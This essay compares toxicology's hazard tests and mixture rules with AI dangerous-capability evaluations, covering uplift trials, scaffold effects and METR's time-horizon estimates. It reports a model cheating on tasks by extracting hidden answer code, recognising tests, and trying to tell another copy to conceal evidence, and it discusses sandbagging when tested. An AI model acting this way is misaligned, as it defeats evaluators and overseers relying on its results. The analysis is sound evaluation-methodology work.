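The success rate has more than tripled, but in groups the size of those in the laboratory trial, that would be about two successes against six, and chance could easily produce that difference. The volunteers in that trial could also repeat a task as often as they liked, so the internet group may have learned through failed attempts some of what the others learned from a model.

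How soon better models will change the laboratory results depends on which obstacle matters most. More accurate advice might help only a little if the main problem was a lack of manual skill, but if the models gave bad advice, newer ones could increase uplift even for equally inexperienced users. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the volunteers' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their example, a 2026 model gave correct recommendations where one from mid-2025 had been wrong.

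Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that society relies too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their colleagues' laboratory experience rather than on an experiment. The trial partly supports their argument, because more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be harder. But very few people in either group completed the core sequence, so the later steps remained a serious obstacle for beginners.

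### How toxicology treats the same variables

A poison's effect also depends on who is exposed to it and how, so toxicologists state the species and route of exposure along with an LD50. AI testers can similarly state the user's skill and circumstances. For its CBRN-3 threshold, for example, Anthropic also assumed that the person had enough funding and up to a year to work.

Toxicology has no equivalent of comparing a model with its rivals. If a shop starts selling a second rat poison, the first may cause fewer additional deaths, since a poisoner could use the second instead, but its hazard category stays the same. Toxicity experiments include untreated animals to show how many would have died anyway, but researchers do not subtract the deaths another poison would have caused.

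### Whether to report capability and uplift separately

Many people would reply that policymakers need to know a model's uplift, because withholding the model prevents little if everyone can do the same harm with a search engine. Anthropic has similarly argued that testers should measure an AI model's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. By late 2026, however, the most accessible alternative for many people may be another company's model.

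The right baseline therefore depends on who is deciding. In the invented example, a company considering whether to withdraw model A would compare 30 per cent with 28 per cent. A government considering a rule for both models would compare 30 per cent with 10 per cent. The government's figure for uplift would be ten times the company's, although the model's weights are the same.

Uplift can also be too broad a criterion. Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that, on a very literal reading, many models already gave "significant help" to the expert teams covered by its threshold for novel weapons, because they made people more productive in general. It has since changed its wording, and according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a threshold now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic reported that its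 models may provide significant uplift to relevant attackers without meeting the new threshold.

The new wording is closer to absolute capability, meaning what a model can do regardless of the alternatives. A model that can replace a rare specialist can still do so once a rival model can too. But the word "scarce" makes the wording depend partly on conditions outside the model, because expertise becomes less scarce as more people acquire it.

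Reporting capability and uplift separately would avoid using one figure to measure both. The capability figure would show how the model performs on stated tasks under stated conditions. The uplift figure would compare success rates with and without the model, and would be reported with details of the users, the tools available to the comparison group and the date. Anthropic's system cards already contain much of this. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a virology test that included images, well above the experts' average of 0.221, yet none of the biologists who used it wrote a complete protocol. A reader might overestimate the immediate danger if shown only the test score, or underestimate the model's knowledge if shown only the protocol results.

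Separate figures would make it easier for a company to emphasise whichever looked better, so it would have to publish both every time. The uplift figure would also need updating more often, because a trial that ended in August 2025 cannot show what novices could do with the models of late 2026, or how much any one of those models adds to the others.

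## Test conditions in toxicology and in AI capability evaluation

An LD50 also depends on the test conditions. A rat with a full stomach may absorb a substance more slowly than a fasted one, and a powder dissolved in oil can act differently from the same powder in water. Toxicologists therefore agree on most of the conditions in advance. AI testers have agreed on far fewer. For example, one model scored either 63 per cent or almost 100 per cent on the same set of games, depending on the software around it.

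The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the main guidelines for testing chemicals. According to the catalogue page for one of them, *Test No. 423*, the collection contains about 150 internationally agreed methods that governments, companies and independent laboratories use to identify hazards.

Regulators in OECD countries also require laboratories to follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on running and documenting a study. The rules cover how staff store the test chemical, maintain equipment and house the animals (Karmaus, Kreutz and colleagues, 2026, *Perspectives on variability of in vivo toxicology studies*). They let an inspector check that the laboratory did what the test guideline specifies.

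Under a 1981 OECD agreement on the mutual acceptance of data, if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to an OECD guideline and Good Laboratory Practice, regulators in the other member countries must accept the data for their own assessments, though they may interpret it differently. Companies therefore don't have to repeat a study for each market, and fewer animals are used in testing. There is no comparable agreement for AI testing yet.

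### One acute oral test, step by step

OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001) sets out a method for finding a chemical's category using few animals. The method usually gives a range for the LD50 rather than an exact value.

The laboratory normally uses female rats, because females tend to be slightly more sensitive when the sexes differ. The rats are 8 to 12 weeks old and have at least five days to get used to their cages. The room is kept at about 22°C, with 12 hours of light and 12 of darkness. Staff withhold food overnight, weigh each rat and give it a single dose through a stomach tube. They watch the animals closely for the first four hours and then check them daily, normally for 14 days.

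The doses are fixed at 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg, which are the upper limits of GHS Categories 1 to 4. Each step uses three rats. If two or three die, the laboratory moves to the next lower dose, unless it already has enough results to assign a category. If one or none dies, it repeats the dose with three more rats before assigning a category or moving to the next higher dose.

Suppose a laboratory knows nothing about the powder in the locked store, which in fact has an LD50 of 40 mg/kg. The OECD recommends starting an unknown substance at 300 mg/kg, for the sake of the animals. The test might go like this:

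1. Three rats receive 300 mg/kg, and all of them die.
2. Three rats receive 50 mg/kg, and two die.
3. Three rats receive 5 mg/kg, and none dies.
4. Three more rats receive 5 mg/kg, and again none dies.

The laboratory stops there, after 12 rats, and places the powder in Category 2.

The guideline also specifies in advance how to score ambiguous cases. Staff must humanely kill any rat that is dying or in severe, lasting distress and count it as a death. Otherwise, a laboratory that killed suffering rats sooner could record fewer deaths and make the same chemical look safer.

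Even so, chance can change the category. Suppose each rat has a 60 per cent chance of dying at 50 mg/kg. The chance that at most one of three rats dies is then about 35 per cent. The laboratory would repeat the dose, and if at most one rat died again, it would place the powder in Category 3. This would happen about 12 per cent of the time (0.35 × 0.35), so roughly one careful laboratory in eight would put the powder in the wrong category.

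### When a new form needs a new test

The United Nations requires standardised test conditions in the GHS so that other laboratories can reproduce a result for the same substance. For health hazards, laboratories can still choose among validated methods. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, accepts three OECD methods in place of the traditional oral toxicity test. These include the stepwise method above and the up-and-down procedure, which the OECD designed to estimate the LD50 itself, with a confidence interval. Someone classifying a chemical can compare the result of either method with the same GHS limits.

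Solids caused more difficulty when officials were drafting the system. In the United Nations' *Testing Conditions for Solids* (1997), a British expert wrote that the idea of classifying substances by their intrinsic properties was "not helpful" for them. A lump of metal may not burn at all. A finer powder of the same metal may burn fast enough to count as a flammable solid, and a very fine one may catch fire on contact with air. Nobody can reliably predict where these changes will occur, so the expert proposed three rules:

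- Laboratories should test a solid in the form in which the supplier presents it.
- If the supplier later sells it in another form that is likely to behave differently in the test, the new form needs its own test.
- The product's name should mention the form if this affects the classification.

For physical hazards, the GHS now requires a substance to be tested in a new physical form, such as a different grain size, only if the change is likely to affect the result.

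The British expert made an exception for oxidising solids, which feed a fire by giving off oxygen. Some fertilisers are sold as coarse pellets that do this in a real fire but pass a small laboratory test, because they are too large to mix properly with the fuel in a small pile. The expert wanted laboratories to grind such solids, where practical, to the same size as the reference material. AI testers have a similar choice between testing a model as customers receive it and preparing it so that a short test can reveal what it might do in the world.

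A single good positive study can justify a GHS classification even when other studies are negative, but assessors must still weigh all the evidence.

### How often repeated toxicity studies agree

Even with all these rules, repeat studies of a chemical's acute oral toxicity in rats gave the same category only about 60 per cent of the time on average. This figure comes from *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022), which used results for 2,441 chemicals with more than one entry in international databases.

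| Category in the first study | Same category in another study | Most common different category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | Category 2 (35%) |
| 2 | 49% | Category 3 (33%) |
| 3 | 62% | Category 4 (29%) |
| 4 | 66% | Category 5 (22%) |
| 5 | 75% | Category 4 (24%) |

Results for a few chemicals varied widely. Two studies of iridium tetrachloride gave LD50s of 4.67 and 1,560 mg/kg, which would put it in Category 1 or Category 4. But most results were much closer, and the researchers calculated a typical margin of uncertainty of ±0.24 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to dividing or multiplying the LD50 by about 1.7. For the powder with an LD50 of 40 mg/kg, the margin runs from 23 to 70 mg/kg, which spans the limit between Categories 2 and 3.

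The 60 per cent figure may be too pessimistic. The databases often contained results copied from one another, so the researchers kept only one of any identical values for a chemical. This must also have removed some independent studies that agreed exactly. The chemicals' structures, properties and uses did not explain the disagreement between studies. The researchers could not tell how much of it came from differences in procedure, because they lacked details such as the strain of rat, its feed and the liquid used to give the dose.

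Results from other animal tests vary too. In one analysis cited in the 2026 review by Karmaus and colleagues, repeat eye irritation tests agreed 94 per cent of the time that a substance needed no classification, but only 16 per cent of the time that it belonged in one of the milder irritant categories. According to the review, OECD guidelines deliberately leave laboratories some choices, including the strain of animal and the statistical methods.

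Results from the rat oral test therefore vary more than one would expect from the precise GHS limits. The test's advantage is that toxicologists have measured this variation. They could do so because thousands of laboratory results used the same unit and broadly similar methods, and many laboratories had tested the same chemicals.

### What changes an AI model's score

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and computation that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Each of these can change a test result, and so can the way testers count successes.

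| Condition | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Clearer instructions may prevent a misunderstanding, or discourage the model from breaking the rules |
| Tools | A model that can run code can check its own work |
| Scaffold | The software decides what the model remembers from earlier steps |
| Extra training | A short course of training may stop refusals or teach the model the format of a task |
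| Number of attempts | A model that usually fails may succeed once in many tries |
| Scoring rule | Testers have to decide whether partial success or success by cheating counts |

Extra training is the hardest of these test conditions to compare with toxicology, because it changes the model's weights, whereas grinding a fertiliser pellet doesn't change its chemistry. Training that only stops the model from refusing probably reveals a skill it already had, while training on many worked examples of the task may teach it a new one.

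The effect of the scaffold is easiest to see on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple-looking computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. The games test harmless skills, but a scaffold can hide a dangerous skill in the same way.

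GPT-5.6 Sol's poor score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest moves once the record of the game became too long. OpenAI changed both settings by using its own scaffold, which kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

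The company has an obvious interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and the results for its next model support it. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for Astra under two scaffolds. The Standard one is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and condense long conversations. These are the scores on games that ARC Prize does not publish, at each setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

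| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with the Standard scaffold and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. It did better with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard scaffold at the highest. More reasoning did not always help, since with the Standard scaffold Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as it did at the low setting. A tester who tried only the Standard scaffold at the low setting would have reported 17.5 per cent for a model that can score 99.9 per cent.

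ARC Prize tried a third scaffold that let Astra write and run code. The model built its own tools for the games, including a program for navigating a maze. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such help.

Comparing scores from different test conditions can make progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on the same scaffold, which is still a very large improvement.

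### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rule had an even larger effect when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. From the results it estimates a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Task length is measured by how long a person would need.

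METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to the successes and failures, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. A strong model completes most of the short tasks, so the estimate of h depends heavily on the few longest ones.

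GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which for METR means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
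|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so the judgement about Sol's danger did not depend on the time horizon.

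The right rule depends on what the test is for. If a company wants to know whether a model can complete a long software engineering task, a stolen answer is a failure. But if a model finds a way into files it was not supposed to read, that is the most useful evidence in the test for someone worried about cyberattacks, and simply marking the attempt as a failure would discard it.

METR already had a rule for scoring attempts in which a model cheats, just as the OECD tells laboratories how to count a dying rat. The rule worked less well for Sol because cheating, once unusual, had become common. METR also thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced a different time horizon under the same rule.

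The uncertainty is larger than in toxicology, although the margins are calculated differently. The top of the typical margin for an LD50 is about 3 times the bottom. Under METR's usual rule, the top of the interval is 8 times the bottom, and leaving out the cheating raises that ratio to nearly 900.

### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose testers set a model a dangerous task 60 times and it fails every time. It would be easy to conclude that the model cannot do it. But if the model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

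chance of no success in n attempts = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, chance of failing 60 times in a row. Sixty failures with no successes therefore rule out only success rates above about 5 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent standard. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

A 5 per cent success rate can matter a great deal to someone who is able to keep trying. Over 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

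1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

or about 92 per cent. The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of failures:

| Failures in the test, with no success | Highest success rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The testers need almost 60 times as many attempts as the attacker to bring the last column down to 5 per cent. That may be feasible for a coding task that takes a few minutes, but not for a trial in which biologists spend 16 hours on each protocol.

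The success rates in the middle column are upper limits. Sixty failures are also compatible with a model that would never succeed, so treating 5 per cent as the best estimate would exaggerate the danger. The arithmetic is valid only if the attempts are independent. If a model fails because it lacks one piece of knowledge, it will probably fail for the same reason on the next 50 tries. An attacker must also be able to recognise a success. Someone attacking software can usually see within seconds whether an attempt has worked, but someone with 50 biological protocols, one of them correct, would still have to find out which one. Many failed attempts on a live computer network may also alert its defenders.

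Toxicologists can use much smaller samples because they ask an easier question. In an OECD limit test, a laboratory gives six rats 2,000 mg/kg of a substance that it expects to be harmless. If none dies, the true death rate at that dose could still be as high as 39 per cent. Even then, the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals, would be above 2,000 mg/kg. Six rats are enough to show that a death rate is below one half, but too few to show that it is below one in a hundred. This matters for dangerous AI capabilities because people worry about rare successes.

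The calculation accounts only for chance under the conditions of the test. OpenAI found that no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game. With OpenAI's own two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. Hundreds more runs with the official scaffold could have made the failure look more certain, even though the model already had the skill.

A negative result is informative if the testers used a version of the model that did not refuse, gave it good tools and put real effort into the prompts. Sixty failures under those conditions show that the model seldom or never succeeds with the methods known at the time, though a better scaffold or a little extra training might change the result. If the model instead refused all 60 requests, the test shows only that its refusals worked on those requests.

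Positive results need less repetition, which fits the GHS rule on a single sound study. One verified success proves that the model can do the task under the stated conditions, even if it failed the other 59 times. To verify a success, testers have to check that the answer was not in the training data, that the model did not cheat and that the outcome was what the task required. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. One success in 60 falls short of a capability under Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis, which requires reliable success, but it could be enough for an attacker who can tell when the model has succeeded.

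### When a model recognises a test

A chemical affects a rat in the same way whether or not the rat is in an official study. An AI model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an artificial-looking company name or a task with an obvious trap, and may then behave better than usual or do worse on a dangerous task than it could. Either would make the result a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

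METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the evaluation environment while it worked. METR did not publish how often this happened. The frequency alone would not show whether it affected the results, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Testers would also need to compare the model's results when it recognises a test with its results when it does not.

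Suppose a model can do a task 30 per cent of the time but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 15 per cent, and testers would still see that it has the ability. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 1.5 per cent, and 60 attempts would produce no success about 40 per cent of the time. More attempts would make a success more likely, but only because the model would occasionally fail to recognise a test.

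METR could read Sol's written reasoning and was somewhat reassured by it. The model's bad behaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggests that the company would also notice something worse. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by the model to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR warned that it could become more worried if a future model showed much less bad behaviour, since the model might have learned to hide it. METR thinks that ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release test does not provide.

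### Comparable scores and worst-case estimates

ARC Prize and OpenAI draw different lessons from the games. ARC Prize wants to use the same minimal scaffold for all companies, so that differences in score reflect differences between models. OpenAI recommends using its own product settings, because these best match how people will use the model. ARC Prize has decided to publish both kinds of score from now on, clearly labeled.

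Dangerous-capability tests need a third kind of test condition, because attackers are not limited to a company's product settings. They may build their own scaffold or combine the model with tools that its developer never considered. A worst-case estimate therefore has to cover what a skilled and determined person could get out of the model, but the result depends on how hard the testers try. If one company spends a week on elicitation and another spends three months, their results are not comparable, and the model tested for only a week will probably appear safer.

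Companies' incentives make this worse. When a low score on a puzzle benchmark embarrassed OpenAI, its staff looked for the cause and traced it to two settings. A high score on a test of how well a model can help with biological weapons would oblige the company to add expensive safeguards, so it doesn't have the same commercial reason to look for a setting that would triple a low score.

A fixed standard scaffold avoids that problem but goes out of date. Developers now train their models to work with scaffolds that preserve reasoning, so a scaffold that discards reasoning will understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones. If testers update the standard, they can't directly compare new results with past ones. They could partly restore the comparison by running a few older models on both versions, much as the British expert's oxidiser test compares each sample with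 a reference material.

Toxicology reports could also serve as a model for AI evaluation reports. The OECD guideline requires a laboratory to list the strain and source of the animals, their diet, the form of the substance, the reason for the starting dose and the result for every animal. An equivalent AI report would name the exact version of the model, the scaffold, the tools, any extra training, the computing budget, the number of attempts at each task and the rule for scoring doubtful cases. If no attempt succeeded, it would also give the upper limit for the success rate. The company could show a government tester the details that would help an attacker and leave them out of the public version. If it later released a scaffold likely to change the result, it would have to repeat the test, just as a supplier has to retest a metal after grinding it into powder.

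Outside testers would help, although their position is often weak. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's staff had to approve the report before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

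A regulator could ask for both a standard run and a worst-case run. For the worst-case run, it could set a minimum amount of expert time, computing and attempts, and let the testers decide how to use them. Different teams would still get different results, as toxicology laboratories do with the same chemical. The regulator could measure this variation by giving several teams the same model and the same resources. This would be expensive, but it would give AI testing something like the 60 per cent figure that toxicologists already have.

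## Chemical mixtures and AI systems built from several parts

Most chemical products are mixtures, and a company that sells paint or weedkiller may know how toxic each ingredient is without having tested the mixture. AI products also tend to combine several parts, such as a model, a search engine and a database, and a company may have test results for the model but none for the whole product. The GHS has rules for classifying untested mixtures, including a formula that estimates a mixture's toxicity from its ingredients. Several of these rules would suit AI systems, but the formula would not.

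### From the whole mixture to its ingredients

The United Nations ranks the evidence on a mixture in order of preference. If a laboratory has tested the complete mixture, the supplier classifies it from those results, using the same criteria as for a single substance. If not, the supplier uses rules called bridging principles to decide whether test results from similar mixtures apply. If bridging is not possible, the supplier estimates the health and environmental hazards from information about the ingredients.

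A test of the whole mixture takes priority because its result already reflects any interactions between the ingredients. Bridging lets suppliers make fuller use of the available data without testing more animals. UNITAR, the United Nations' training and research institute, lists six bridging principles in its teaching slides. For acute toxicity, they work roughly as follows.

| Principle | What the supplier may assume |
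|---|---|
| Dilution | A tested mixture keeps its category if the added liquid is no more toxic than the least toxic original ingredient |
| Batching | A new batch from the same manufacturer is as toxic as the tested one, unless there is reason to suspect a significant variation |
| Concentration | A Category 1 mixture stays in Category 1 if it contains more of its Category 1 ingredients |
| Interpolation | A mixture with the same ingredients as two tested mixtures, in amounts between theirs, shares their category if they are both in the same one |
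| Similar mixtures | A mixture keeps its category if an equal amount of an equally toxic ingredient replaces one of its ingredients |
| Aerosols | A spray has the same category for swallowing and skin contact as the tested liquid |

The rules on dilution, similar mixtures and aerosols apply only if the new ingredient is unlikely to affect the toxicity of the others.

### The additivity formula

To estimate acute toxicity from the ingredients, the supplier uses the additivity formula:

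100 / ATEmix = Σ (Cᵢ / ATEᵢ)

ATEmix is the acute toxicity estimate for the mixture, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight for substances that people might swallow. Cᵢ is the percentage of ingredient i in the mixture, and ATEᵢ is that ingredient's estimate, usually its LD50. Σ means that the supplier adds up Cᵢ / ATEᵢ for all relevant ingredients. An ingredient is normally relevant if it makes up at least 1 per cent of the mixture, though a very toxic one can matter in smaller amounts. The supplier leaves out harmless ingredients such as water and sugar.

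Suppose a cleaning fluid contains 10 per cent of an ingredient with an estimate of 100 mg/kg and 30 per cent of one with an estimate of 500 mg/kg. The rest is water.

- 10/100 + 30/500 = 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16
- ATEmix = 100 / 0.16 = 625 mg/kg

The fluid belongs in Category 4, which covers estimates over 300 and up to 2,000 mg/kg, although the more toxic ingredient alone would be in Category 3.

The formula adds up fractions of a lethal dose. A rat that swallows 625 mg/kg of the fluid gets 62.5 mg/kg of the stronger ingredient, which is 62.5 per cent of that ingredient's LD50, and 187.5 mg/kg of the weaker one, which is 37.5 per cent. These add up to 100 per cent, as if both ingredients were portions of the same poison. Toxicologists call this concentration addition. *Can Pharmaceutical Excipients Threaten the Aquatic Environment?*, a study of the inactive ingredients in medicines, uses a similar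 formula to predict how much a mixture will dim the light of glowing bacteria.

If the supplier knows only an ingredient's category, the GHS provides a cautious substitute value from the lower part of the range, such as 5 mg/kg for oral Category 2. Suppose a mixture contains 10 per cent of the powder from the locked store, which has an LD50 of 40 mg/kg, and 90 per cent water. The formula gives 400 mg/kg, which is in Category 4. A supplier who knows only that the powder is in Category 2 would use 5 mg/kg, get a result of 50 mg/kg, and put the mixture in Category 2 as well. Companies can therefore help their customers avoid an unnecessarily severe label by sharing their data and not just the category.

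*Performance of the GHS Mixtures Equation for Predicting Acute Oral Toxicity* (Hamm, Allen and colleagues, 2021) compared the formula's predictions with animal test results for 671 products, mostly farm chemicals. The formula gave the same GHS category as the animal test for 72 per cent of the products and agreed most often for the least toxic ones. Of the 50 products that tested as Category 3, the formula put only 10 in that category and rated 36 as less toxic. Only four products tested as Category 2 and none as Category 1, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well the formula works for the most toxic mixtures.

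Hamm and colleagues point out that animal tests vary too, and that repeating one could also make a product look less toxic. This is probably only part of the explanation. Repeat studies of single chemicals in Category 3 agreed 62 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the formula, although the two sets of products were very different. Interactions between ingredients can also cause errors. *Equations for estimating binary mixture toxicity* (Dawson and Schultz, 2025) reports experiments in which some pairs of chemicals were slightly more toxic than standard formulas predicted, some matched the predictions and some were less toxic.

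### Carcinogens, unknown ingredients and synergy

For carcinogens, suppliers use concentration limits instead of the additivity formula. A mixture counts as a Category 1 carcinogen if any one Category 1 carcinogen makes up at least 0.1 per cent of it. For suspected carcinogens (Category 2), the limit is either 0.1 or 1 per cent, depending on the authority. If a suspected carcinogen makes up between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the mixture, the safety data sheet must mention it, but a label warning is optional.

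The supplier compares each carcinogen with the limit separately, so two Category 1 carcinogens at 0.06 per cent each do not trigger the classification. But the limits are only defaults, and a supplier who knows that an ingredient is hazardous at a lower concentration should classify the mixture on that basis.

For cancer, inherited mutations and harm to reproduction, suppliers normally begin with the ingredients, because reliable tests of the whole mixture are rare. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, makes the same exception to the usual order of evidence. Even a test of the whole mixture may miss a carcinogen that makes up a tiny part of it, if it causes too few tumours to detect.

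The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), as it stood in June 2015, required suppliers to consider a test of a mixture if it revealed a cancer hazard that the data on the ingredients had missed. But it did not let them use a negative test to override data showing that an ingredient was a carcinogen.

If nobody knows how toxic an ingredient is, and it makes up at least 1 per cent of the mixture, the supplier classifies the mixture from the other ingredients. The supplier must also state what percentage of the mixture is of unknown toxicity. If the unknown ingredients make up more than 10 per cent in total, the formula changes to

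(100 − Cunknown) / ATEmix = Σ (Cᵢ / ATEᵢ)

where Cunknown is their combined percentage. If 20 per cent of the cleaning fluid were an unstudied solvent instead of water, the estimate would be 80 / 0.16, or 500 mg/kg. If the whole 60 per cent were unstudied, it would be 250 mg/kg, and the fluid would move into Category 3. The correction gives the same result as assuming that the unknown part is as toxic, gram for gram, as the average of everything else. This is a reasonable guess for many solvents, but it would badly underestimate a strong poison.

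Ingredients can also strengthen each other's effects (synergy) or weaken them (antagonism). The additivity formula accounts for neither. The United Nations therefore requires suppliers to consider all available information about possible synergy, but lets them use antagonism to justify a milder category only if they have sufficient data.

All these rules apply only to ingredients that do not react, because the GHS defines a mixture as two or more substances "in which they do not react". If ingredients react during manufacture and form a new product, the supplier must evaluate and classify that product from scratch. For example, the resin and hardener in epoxy glue react to form a hard plastic, and averaging their hazards would not give the hazards of the plastic. The GHS allows for very slow reactions, such as those with oxygen in the air, because they usually produce too little new substance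 to affect the classification.

### A task with two steps

An additivity formula for AI would estimate what a system can do from the scores of its parts. An example with invented numbers shows why this fails. The task is to transcribe a faded medieval letter and then translate it. One model is good at reading old handwriting, and another is good at old languages.

| Who does the work | Chance of transcribing correctly | Chance of translating correctly | Chance of completing the task |
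|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% |
| Translation model | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Each model doing what it is good at | 0.9 | 0.9 | 81% |

Both steps have to succeed, so their chances multiply if success at one doesn't affect success at the other. Each model alone completes 9 per cent of the letters (0.9 × 0.1), while the two together complete 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9).

Adding the two overall scores gives only 18 per cent. Toxicologists have another standard formula, called independent action, for chemicals that cause harm in separate ways. As *Can Pharmaceutical Excipients Threaten the Aquatic Environment?* gives it, the combined effect is

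E = 1 − (1 − eA)(1 − eB)

where eA and eB are the effects of the two chemicals alone. For the two models, this comes to 1 − 0.91 × 0.91, or about 17 per cent. That is the chance that at least one of them succeeds when each attempts the whole task separately. It leaves out the possibility of one model taking over from the other halfway through.

A more complicated formula would not help if it used only the overall scores. Suppose two other models both have a 0.3 chance of success at each step. Each also completes 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of the letters alone, and they complete the same share if they divide the steps between them. Any formula that starts from two scores of 9 per cent must give the same answer for both pairs, although the first pair completes 81 per cent of the letters together.

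When concentration addition works, it is because more of one poison can make up for less of another. The parts of an AI system cannot always substitute for each other in this way. For example, if a system transcribes speech and then translates it, a perfect transcription cannot make up for a wrong translation.

If testers have scores for each step, they can calculate the 81 per cent by multiplying the best score for each. But they have to know what the steps are, and whoever assembles the system has to know which model to use for each one. Choosing at random would give an average chance of 50 per cent per step and 25 per cent for the whole task. The models may also correct each other's mistakes, or pass on errors that the other handles especially badly. In that case the step scores no longer predict the result, and testers have to try the whole system.

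### Capabilities from the model and from its tools

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) defines a general-purpose AI system as one that contains at least one general-purpose model. Its examples include ChatGPT, which combined a model with a content filter, and AutoGPT, which uses several models, or several copies of one model, together. Other systems contain databases, laboratory equipment or specialised biological models trained on data such as protein sequences. A specialised model can be hard for a beginner to operate, but a general-purpose model may be able to operate it for them.

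An inherent capability is one that a model has without outside tools, and a tool-given capability is one that it has only with a particular tool. Testers can tell them apart by trying different models with and without the tool. Suppose two models have these success rates at some task (again invented):

| Model | No tool | With an analysis program | With a database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 2% | 70% | 4% |
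| Stronger model | 5% | 75% | 75% |

The analysis program makes both models successful, so most of the capability comes from the program. The database helps only the stronger model, so that capability depends on having both the database and the stronger model. Someone who saw only the stronger model's scores could not tell the two cases apart, because it reaches 75 per cent with either tool. Restricting the stronger model would prevent most of the successes that depend on the database, but few of those that depend on the analysis program, because people could use the program with the weaker model.

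The distinction is less clear when a model makes its own tools, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote a maze program in ARC Prize's games. ARC Prize credited the result to the model and its tools together. For judging danger, though, it is better to count the program as part of what Astra can do, because an exact copy of the model that could run code would probably write a similar program.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

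A person using a model is also a combined system, and the uplift trials show that such a system can do better or worse than its parts. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI models made novices far more accurate, but the models alone often did better than the novices using them. In Anthropic's small protocol trial, biologists using Claude Mythos Preview did no better than the model working alone with tools.

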